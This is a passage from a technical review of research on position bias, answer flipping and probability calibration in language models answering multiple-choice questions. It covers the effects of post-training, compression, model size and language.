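The first two rows cover two-option tests and models that do well on four-option tests. In these rows, the cap alone produces a correlation as strong as the observed one, so the observed correlation isn't evidence that anything besides arithmetic links accuracy to flips. In the other two rows, models had four options and an accuracy of 75% or less, so they could have flipped on every question. The more accurate ones still flipped less.

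Accuracy and flip rate also come from the same answers, so a few odd questions might affect both. Ok and colleagues therefore measured them on separate data. The correlation between the two was −0.94 when they came from different questions, −0.89 with different benchmarks and −0.98 with different orderings.

Accuracy is weaker evidence about a model's uncertainty than the gap in probability between its top two options, because a model could be right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

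### Where the changed answers go

The conjecture also requires the model to prefer some option letters over others. If this preference decides the answer when options are nearly tied, the changed answers should fall more often on the preferred letters. The bias would then appear as positional skew, the unevenness of the changed answers across the letters.

Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter preferences from 5% of a benchmark's questions and measured the skew on the other 95%. Models with more uneven preferences tended to have a larger skew, with a rank correlation of 0.50 after adjusting for accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 with a simpler estimate of the preferences.

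The estimate also matched the direction of the changes. Ok and colleagues compared the letters the estimate favoured with the letters the changed answers fell on, using the cosine between the two patterns. A cosine of 1 means the patterns lean the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median cosine was 0.87 for four-option questions. When the researchers shuffled the letters in the estimate, so that a preference for A might become a preference for C, the median fell to −0.10.

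Dividing out the estimated preference lowered the skew by about 36% on average, while dividing out a shuffled version of that estimate raised it by about 34%. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it changes only the model's output scores, not the network itself. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33), which is roughly what one would expect if whether an answer changes depends mostly on the model's uncertainty, and the direction of the change depends mostly on the option letters.

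However, answers can flip without a consistent letter preference. GPT-6 Luna had a high flip rate on MMLU but a skew of just 0.011, and a conservative statistical test detected no skew in it or in the other two closed models. Random variation can also change an answer when the model is nearly undecided, and it changed many of Luna's answers even when the option order stayed the same. A link between small gaps and flips therefore shows that uncertainty matters, but not whether a letter preference or random variation caused the flip.

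Ok and colleagues leave open whether a model's internal uncertainty causes its answers to flip. The gap and the flips are both outputs of the model, and something else about a question could produce both.

### Taking the evidence away

One way to get closer to a cause is to make a model less sure and see what happens to its position bias. Labruna and colleagues did this in their June 2025 study of Italian two-option questions, for which Gemini 2 had written the wrong answers. Five models answered every question in both orders under three conditions:

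- **Low uncertainty:** the prompt included the passage that contained the answer.
- **Medium uncertainty:** the passage was missing, but the two answers were the same.
- **High uncertainty:** the passage was missing and both answers were irrelevant to the question, so neither was correct.

Under the preference-times-belief model, removing the passage should push $m$ towards zero on many questions, so a bias that was too small to change the answers before should start to decide them.

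The table shows each model's score with the target answer first minus its score with the target answer second, in percentage points. Positive numbers indicate a lean towards the first answer, and negative numbers a lean towards the second. In the high-uncertainty condition, the target is one of the two irrelevant answers. The last two columns come from two other tests in the same study, described below.

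| Model | Low | Medium | High | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

For all five models, the size of the difference grew from low to medium uncertainty and again from medium to high. With the passage in the prompt, four of the five were within about two points of even. This is the best evidence so far that uncertainty makes position matter more, because the researchers changed the information available but kept the same questions and, in the first two conditions, the same answers.

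When Labruna and colleagues took the passage away, they also changed the instruction, so the test isn't perfectly clean. They asked for the correct answer in the low-uncertainty condition, but in the others they told the model to pick the more plausible answer if neither seemed correct. Llama gave many invalid replies without the passage, so its large differences are hard to interpret, but Gemma gave almost none and its bias grew too. They also set the levels of uncertainty through the design of the questions and didn't measure the models' probabilities. Their claim that bias grows "exponentially" is too strong, because three conditions with no numerical scale can't show the shape of a curve.

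The signs in the table conflict with any theory that gives each model one fixed preference. Gemma leaned slightly towards the first answer when given the passage and clearly towards the second when both answers were irrelevant. Phi-4 changed direction twice. If $b$ were constant, greater doubt would make the same lean more visible but never reverse it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's wording allows for such reversals because they let the bias depend on the question.

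The other two tests show the same pattern more strongly. In WebGPT, the models had to choose the more useful of two long answers to a question, and human ratings determined the correct choice. Four of the five models favoured the first answer. In Winning Arguments, they had to choose which of two Reddit replies had persuaded the original poster, without seeing the original post, and all five strongly favoured the second. Gemma picked the persuasive reply 82.3% of the time when it came second and 30.2% when it came first. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this preference from online debates, where a stronger argument often follows a weaker one to rebut it.

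## How well do the two signals predict whether an answer is right?

Early results for letter probabilities were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU and other benchmarks. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options by letter, even on TruthfulQA, a deliberately tricky test. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

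Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. A model can get many answers wrong on a task and still assign probabilities that match how often its answers are right.

### What post-training changes

Chat models go through further training, called post-training, which can worsen their calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The model was highly calibrated before post-training and much less so afterward.

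This is probably because the two training stages reward different things. When a model learns to predict text, it does best by giving a probability of 70% to a continuation that follows 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people rate highly, so a model does best by giving the top-rated reply every time, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

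*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were both better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The experiment measured calibration over the meanings of written answers, so it is only indirect evidence about option letters.

Post-training may just exaggerate the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

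### Miscalibrated but still useful

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five benchmarks in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose, without rescaling it over the options. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated (correlation −0.21, which could easily be chance).

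Right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart in more accurate models. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its AUC was 0.83, and for the ten most accurate models the AUC was better than chance in 99 of 100 tests.

Plaut and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities could help a model decide when not to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2 and declining to answer scored 0. If a model's probability $p$ of being right were calibrated, it should answer whenever

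$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The probabilities weren't calibrated, so the researchers chose each model's cut-off using 20 questions with known answers. The table shows points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Score answering everything | Score with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
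| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR were almost equally accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about three times as much from the cut-off because its probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones. Falcon's large gain means little, since a model that declined every question would score 0.

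### Measurements from 2026

Overconfidence can be extreme in newer chat models too. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,816 English medical questions. The model's average confidence was 94.8%, but its accuracy was 56.1%. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 8.7 cut the expected calibration error from 0.39 to 0.07. With only two plausible options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.63.

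Mariya calculated an AUC of 0.734 from the difference between the top two options' log probabilities. The temperature couldn't improve this AUC because dividing every difference by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

After this correction, a second model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, had an even lower calibration error of 0.042, but its AUC on the same questions was only 0.600. Most of its corrected confidences were close to its overall accuracy of 37%, so they were roughly right on average but of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

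Corrections also need checking on each new kind of question. Mariya's best temperature for Qwen was 10.9 on a second set of medical questions. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested methods that learn a curve relating a model's confidence to its observed accuracy. These generally reduced calibration error on the kind of mathematics questions used to fit them, but how well they worked on other kinds of questions depended on the model and dataset. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that improving calibration can worsen discrimination.

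Evidence about the newest closed models is scarce because few of them return probabilities. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (*Jev in Medicine*) obtained token probabilities from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off. They compared these with the probabilities written in the model's reply for the same answers. In one test the model diagnosed difficult cases, and in the other it drew conclusions from research abstracts.

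| | Diagnoses | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Calibration error, token probabilities | 0.184 | 0.228 |
| Calibration error, stated probabilities | 0.097 | 0.140 |
| AUC, token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.560 |
| AUC, stated probabilities | 0.728 | 0.786 |

Plaut and colleagues expected discrimination to keep improving as models became more capable. An AUC of 0.560 from a model this accurate is evidence against that, but the API may partly explain the low score, because it returned only one token's probability for 461 of the 500 abstracts. If the study rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, as it did elsewhere, all 461 answers would tie at 1. The AUC then couldn't have exceeded about 0.67, however good the underlying signal was. The limit is much higher for the diagnoses, where the token probabilities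 still did worse than the stated ones.

The decision model Jev, which is trained to give calibrated option probabilities, did better on medical exam questions, with a calibration error of 0.063 and an AUC of 0.845. On the difficult diagnoses, its AUC fell to 0.645, and about a quarter of its answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong. Even on the exam questions, its better probabilities gave no practical advantage. In the highest-confidence half of each model's answers, Jev was right 93.9% of the time and GPT-6 Sol without reasoning 94.8%, because GPT-6 Sol was more accurate overall.

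### Both signals on the same questions

Zotos and colleagues compared first-token probability and choice-order probability in nine open-weight models on three exams: biopsychology, medical licensing and English reading. They measured both signals for the option the model chose. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two largest models.

| Exam | Accuracy | First-token probability when right | When wrong | Choice-order probability when right | When wrong |
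|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology | 94.1% | 0.971 | 0.808 | 0.981 | 0.875 |
| Medical licensing | 84.9% | 0.930 | 0.668 | 0.948 | 0.726 |
| English reading | 91.4% | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.971 | 0.766 |

Both averages were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, for all nine models on all three exams. The only exception was a compressed version of Phi-3.5, whose choice-order probability was slightly higher for wrong answers on the medical and reading exams. It got 19% of the medical questions and 25% of the reading questions right.

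On average, right and wrong answers differed more in first-token probability than in option-order sensitivity in 24 of the 27 combinations of model and exam. The three exceptions all came from Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't establish that first-token probability is the better signal, because a difference in averages doesn't show how much the values for right and wrong answers overlap.

The AUC can't be worked out from the average confidence of right and wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B on the medical questions, those averages are 0.930 and 0.668. If every right answer had a confidence of 0.930 and every wrong answer had 0.668, the AUC would be a perfect 1. But the averages would be the same if 60% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.95 and the rest had 0.245. The right answer would then have the higher confidence in only 40% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUC would be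 0.40, worse than chance. The real value is probably between these two.

Average confidence is also a poor test of calibration. Qwen2.5-72B's average confidence on the medical questions works out at 0.89, close to its accuracy of 0.85. A model could get that close by being far too confident on hard questions and too doubtful on easy ones. A calibration curve, which plots accuracy at each level of confidence, would reveal this.

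### Predicting how students do

Zotos and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict what share of students would answer each question correctly. Its inputs were the nine models' signals for the correct option.

They measured its error on held-out questions as the root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the share of students and gives large errors more weight. The constant guess in the table predicts the same difficulty for every question.

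| Information used | Biopsychology | Medical licensing | English reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.1667 | 0.3110 | 0.1833 |
| Choice-order probability | 0.1543 | 0.3155 | 0.1788 |
| First-token probability | 0.1473 | 0.3041 | 0.1770 |
| Both signals | 0.1460 | 0.3034 | 0.1754 |

The difficulty of the medical questions is on a different scale, so errors can be compared only within a column. First-token probability did better than choice-order probability on every exam, and on the medical questions choice-order probability alone did worse than the constant guess.

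Based on squared errors, the two signals together accounted for about 23% of the variation in difficulty in biopsychology, 8% in reading and 5% in the medical exam. Adding choice-order probability to first-token probability lowered the error by at most 0.0016. This reduction could be noise, because the results varied by up to 0.002 when the researchers repeated the training, and each exam had only 201 to 246 test questions.

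The signals were more useful when combined with the wording of the questions. In biopsychology, word frequencies alone gave an error of 0.1479, and adding first-token probability reduced it to 0.1361. Adding choice-order probability as well reduced it only slightly further, to 0.1359.

A question's difficulty for students can differ from a model's chance of getting it wrong. A strong model may be almost certain of an answer that half the students miss, and its probabilities then contain little information about how hard the question is for students. Zotos and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach.

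### Why the second signal adds so little

Both signals came from the same orderings of each question. If the model always answers with its most probable letter, choice-order probability is a rounded version of the average first-token probability, in which the most probable option in each ordering counts as 1 and the others as 0. Three invented cases with two options show what each signal misses.

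| Probability of Canberra across ten orderings | Average | Choice-order probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 in all ten | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 in all ten | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 in five, 0.30 in five | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Choice-order probability is the same in the first two cases, although the model is far less sure in the second, and the average is the same in the last two, although the answer depends on the order only in the third. Choice-order probability can therefore add information when a model strongly prefers a particular letter, but a model with a high average usually also gives the same answer when the options are reordered.

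This redundancy applies when the average covers several orderings. If only one ordering has been tested, a second could add information, because a single ordering can't separate the effect of an option's content on its probability from the effect of its letter.

### Short answers without options

A similar overlap appears when models answer in their own words. In August 2026, Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 2,000 trivia questions. They measured confidence from the entropy $H$ of the 100 most probable tokens at the first word of the answer:

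$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

First-token confidence is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. Gabriel and Wang compared it with semantic agreement, which requires ten more sampled answers and a second model to judge which of them mean the same thing. First-token confidence had an average AUC of 0.820, and semantic agreement had 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the two measures appear to predict correctness about equally well.

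Combining the two scores raised the AUC by only 0.021 on average. The sampled answers are drawn from the model's own probabilities, and Gabriel and Wang argue that much of the uncertainty that sampling reveals is already visible at the first token.

Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave an average AUC of only 0.700, so the two methods ranked in the opposite order from the GPT-6 Sol result. The models, questions and answer formats all differed, so neither method is reliably better.

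These findings apply to option letters only by analogy, as do the earlier entropy results for trivia questions. The study also tested only small models, and its AUC was 0.875 on one set of questions but only 0.764 on the other.

### Confident mistakes

A probability cut-off can't remove wrong answers that the model gives the same high probability as right ones. In Mariya's English test, Qwen2.5-7B gave 68.9% of its answers a probability above 0.99, and about a third of those were wrong. These wrong answers made up more than half of its mistakes.

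Reordering the options misses many confident mistakes too. When Qwen2.5-72B got a biopsychology question wrong, it chose the same wrong text in about 88% of orderings on average. A wrong answer that never changes has a choice-order probability of 1, just as a right one does. The average comes from only about 48 mistakes, but it shows that consistency is weak evidence of a right answer when a strong model has learned something false.

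Stated probabilities have the same weakness. On medical exam questions, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning on, gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. Most of its mistakes were on questions where none of the ordinary options was right, so this share would probably differ on a normal exam.

### Sets of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction uses option probabilities to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. The usual version has three steps:

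1. Take $m$ questions with known answers, and give each a score of 1 minus the option probability of the correct answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For an error rate of $\alpha$, let the threshold be the score at position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

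Suppose nine questions have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, so the set includes options with a probability of at least 0.30. In the Australian example from the start, where Canberra had an option probability of 0.67 and Sydney 0.25, the set includes only Canberra. For 90% coverage, the threshold rises to 0.90, so the set includes both cities.

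The method assumes the new question is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all $m+1$ scores, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. If the new questions come from a harder exam, the guarantee no longer holds.

Mariya tested this on the English questions and on 4,927 Arabic ones, and coverage was always within 0.6 percentage points of the target. The table shows the results for 90% coverage after temperature scaling. The last column, calculated from Mariya's figures, leaves out the sets that contained every option, since those always include the right answer.

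| Model and questions | Average share of options kept | Sets with one option | Sets with every option | Coverage of the remaining sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 23% | 25% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 5% | 40% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 1% | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 0.2% | 67% | 70% |

All four rows meet the 90% target, but some sets are much more useful than others. For Jais on the Arabic questions, two-thirds of the sets included every option. The rest included about 67% of the options and contained the right answer 70% of the time, barely better than picking the same number of options at random. Qwen's English sets were much more informative. Those that left out at least one option included about half the options and contained the right answer 87% of the time.

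The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the model can still be confidently wrong on a particular question. If it puts 0.99 on Sydney and Sydney is wrong, the set will usually contain only that wrong answer.

### Certainty about a coin toss

A token's probability, even when very high, may not match the probability of the event it describes. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Both replied "heads" in all ten runs, with an average probability of at least 0.998, although the true chance is 0.5. Asking for a fair coin made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 also rolled a 4 every time, with a probability of 0.96 on an ordinary die and 0.92 on one described as fair, although the true chance is about 0.17.

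Both models could explain the correct odds in conversation, so they had the relevant knowledge. The token probability measures how likely a model is to write "heads", which is an acceptable reply to the request. An earlier study, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), found similar failures when the prompt itself contained the odds, for example by giving the numbers of red and blue marbles in a bag.

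A multiple-choice question can avoid this confusion by listing probabilities as the options. If a question asks for the chance of heads and lists 25%, 50% and 75%, a probability of 0.99 on the letter beside 50% is the model's confidence that 50% is the correct answer, and we can use the answer key to check whether that confidence is justified.

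## How do the signals differ across model families, sizes and languages?

A first-token probability of 0.6 can indicate doubt in one model and unusual confidence in another. On the medical licensing questions that Zotos and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B was right more often than Qwen2.5-3B but gave its answers far lower probabilities. The table shows results for their Llama and Qwen models. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average probability over right and wrong answers.

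| Model | Accuracy | First-token probability when right | When wrong | Over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.4% | 0.618 | 0.428 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7% | 0.371 | 0.290 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5% | 0.849 | 0.493 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.7% | 0.670 | 0.563 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.4% | 0.897 | 0.699 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% | 0.898 | 0.659 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.9% | 0.930 | 0.668 | 0.89 |

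Qwen2.5-3B assigned a higher average probability to its wrong answers than Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its right ones. A shared cut-off of 0.5 would accept a typical wrong answer from the Qwen model and reject a typical right answer from the Llama model, so each model needs its own cut-off.

Average confidence was below accuracy for all three Llama models and above it for all four Qwen models. The same was true on the biopsychology and English reading exams. The study didn't investigate the cause. Differences in post-training could explain it, and averaging over ten option orders also lowers the probability of any answer that a model favored because of its letter.

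Choice-order probability is somewhat easier to compare across models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B were almost equally consistent on the medical questions, averaging 0.915 and 0.914 over all answers, although their average first-token probabilities differed by 0.08. For right answers, the two small models differed by 0.10 in choice-order probability, compared with 0.30 in first-token probability.

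Families also differ in how often their answers flip. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that Llama was the most sensitive to option order, followed by Qwen, with GPT and Claude less sensitive. But flip rate follows accuracy so closely that ranking families by flip rate may mostly rank them by accuracy. Across the 41 open-weight models that Ok and colleagues tested, differences in flip rate and in positional skew contributed about equally to differences in pooled SD, so families may differ in either one.

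### What compression changes

Many people run compressed models, which store each weight (a number learned in training) in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Zotos and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of each of their nine models. For eight of them, the first-token probability of right answers changed little, by at most 0.08. Accuracy for these eight rose in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and exam, although the paper describes the compressed models as generally less accurate.

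Confidence can still shift when accuracy barely changes. On the reading exam, compression lowered Yi-34B's accuracy only from 84.1% to 83.1%, but the average probability of its right answers fell from 0.873 to 0.794.

Phi-3.5 was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 28.8% on biopsychology and from 57.1% to 18.9% on the medical questions. Its first-token probability on the medical questions fell to 0.319 for right answers and 0.306 for wrong ones, so it no longer separated them. Compression did little harm to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which are about the same size. This suggests a problem with this compressed version of Phi-3.5, not with 4-bit compression in general.

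Phi-3.5's low probabilities were a sign that something was wrong, but Khan, L and Misri (2026) show in *Bits or permutations?* that a damaged model can also stay confident. They rounded the weights of two small Qwen3 models to fewer bits and asked each model 1,200 four-option questions in eight orderings. Confidence here is the largest option probability in a single ordering.

| Model and precision | Accuracy | Flip rate over eight orderings | Most frequent letter | Average confidence | AUC |
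|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 76.9% | D (40%) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 92.9% | A (78%) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4% | 100% | A (87%) | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 54.7% | A (29%) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 64.2% | B (37%) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3 bits | 26.6% | 100% | A (72%) | 0.62 | 0.50 |

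At 3 bits, the smaller model's answers were no better than guesses, yet its average confidence was higher than before compression, with most of it on the letter A. Averaging each answer text's probability over four orderings reverses this trend, and the model's average confidence falls from 0.58 at 16 bits to 0.39 at 4 bits and 0.31 at 3 bits. The low values for Phi-3.5 were also averages over orderings, so its confidence under a single ordering might not have been as low.

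Compression also changed which questions had unstable answers. Without it, the 0.6B model almost never changed its answer on the questions where its leading option was furthest ahead. At 4 bits, it gave different answers to two orderings of the options in those questions about half the time. Khan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between each question's instability before and after 4-bit compression was only 0.20 for the 0.6B model and 0.64 for the 1.7B model. At 8 bits, the correlations were at least 0.95. A list of doubtful questions made with the uncompressed model is therefore still useful at 8 bits but may be nearly useless at 4.

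Rounding probably does less damage in everyday use than it did here, because Khan and colleagues used the simplest rounding method and very small models. Random noise of the same size as the rounding errors did similar damage, and two draws of this noise gave the 0.6B model quite different letter preferences, so the changes are hard to attribute to rounding itself.

Other methods do less harm but still affect confidence. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit compression lowered confidence in the correct answer, mostly on questions where the original model was already unsure. Some methods use sample text to decide how to compress a model. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found the largest average shifts in confidence and in the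 margins between answers when that text was generic.

### Siblings with different favourite letters

Before compression, the two Qwen3 models favoured different letters, D and A. This fits the 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that models of different sizes trained on the same data have no consistent favourite. They did find some consistency within a single model, with llama-30B leaning towards A and B on several benchmarks, and gpt-3.5-turbo towards C and B. A letter preference seems to depend more on a model's particular weights than on its family or the subject, and even rounding those weights can change the preferred letter.

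Instability on each question was also only weakly correlated between the two uncompressed Qwen3 models, with a rank correlation of 0.27. An ambiguous or badly written question should affect both models, so order sensitivity in one model is weak evidence that a question has either problem.

### Does scale reduce position bias?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces position bias. They moved the correct answer to every MMLU question to A, B, C and D in turn and tested eight models with thinking turned off. The table shows the accuracy range when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.2's size.

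| Model | Parameters | Range, no examples | Range, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 points | 56.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 8.6 points | 19.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 points | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
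| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 points | 7.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | unknown | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |

The smallest model clearly has the most position bias, but among the larger models, bias doesn't always decrease with size. Without examples, Qwen3-235B has a wider range than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a range five times that of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. With more than 14,000 questions per placement, chance would typically produce a range of less than one point, so these differences are real.

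For the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between parameter count and range without examples is about −0.36, which could easily be chance with so few models. Leaving out Qwen3-1.7B brings the correlation close to zero. The results support a narrower claim, that very small models are especially biased.

Total parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters, respectively, for each token. Ordered by the number of parameters used per token, the five Qwen3 models have ranges of 56.9, 19.8, 6.2, 10.1 and 3.4 points with five examples, a nearly steady decline. The ranges without examples fit this order less well, and five models from one family are too few to establish which measure is better.

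Zheng and colleagues' older results suggest that post-training can cancel the benefit of size. Without examples in the prompt, RStd on MMLU for the base Llama 2 models fell from 23.0 points at 7B to 7.5 at 13B and 4.1 at 70B. The chat versions had an RStd of 13.5, 14.3 and 12.8 at the same sizes, so post-training reduced the smallest model's bias but tripled the largest one's.

Size has a clearer effect on how often answers change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, while small models changed 25% to 30%.

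The paper attributes the small models' changed answers to randomness rather than position, because about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. That balance isn't good evidence, because a strongly biased model would show it too. A shuffle moves the correct answer onto a favoured letter about as often as off one. Repeating the questions in their original order would have been a better test.

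Larger models also have an advantage with much longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that most models chose more often from the beginning as the list grew. This shift was strongest in smaller models. The preference remained when the numbering ran backwards, so it came from position, not the labels.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), language models graded text by choosing from a list of scores, and the strength of their position bias depended on model family, not size.

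These mixed results fit the finding of Ok and colleagues that accuracy is closely tied to flip rate but only weakly to positional skew.

### The effect of worked examples

Adding five worked examples to the prompt widened the range for three of Li and colleagues' eight models and narrowed it for the other five. The most extreme case was Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from the narrowest range to one of the widest. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may be unevenly distributed, so that the models pick up a preference for certain letters. They didn't test this by changing those letters.

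Examples helped more consistently in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where they lowered RStd on MMLU for 17 of 20 models. The two studies used different examples and different models, so a bias measured with one set of examples may not hold for another.

### Other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the test in four other languages using translated MMLU questions. In these tests the models reasoned step by step before answering, so the results can't be compared with the direct-answer ranges above and don't measure first-token probabilities. The table gives accuracy ranges in percentage points.

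| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
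| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The range was wider than in English in 30 of the 32 cases. This is partly because the other languages had only 1,425 questions each, few enough for chance to produce a range of two or three points. Chance could explain all of DeepSeek-V4's differences, but not the ranges above ten points.

The hardest language varied by model. Qwen3-32B had almost no bias in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish but a range of 29.5 points in Arabic. GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point range in Chinese and did much better in the other languages. A shortage of training text might explain some of the wide ranges, but probably not GPT-5.2's range in Chinese, which is one of the most common languages online. The scoring could also have contributed, because Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its letter matched the key exactly. A reply in an unexpected format may have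 counted as wrong, and they don't report how often this happened.

A model that passes an order test in English may therefore fail it in another language, even if it is a large one.

### Moving a passage instead of an option

Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared position effects and uncertainty in five languages, although with passages and not answer options. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B a question and a list of passages, only one of them relevant, and moved that passage to the beginning, middle or end of the list. The models answered in their own words, and another language model marked the answers. These are the accuracies with the plainest prompt:

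| Language | Llama, passage first | Llama, passage last | Qwen, passage first | Qwen, passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 93.0% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Russian | 90.6% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| German | 71.9% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Hindi | 72.9% | 64.4% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Vietnamese | 73.7% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 70.0% |

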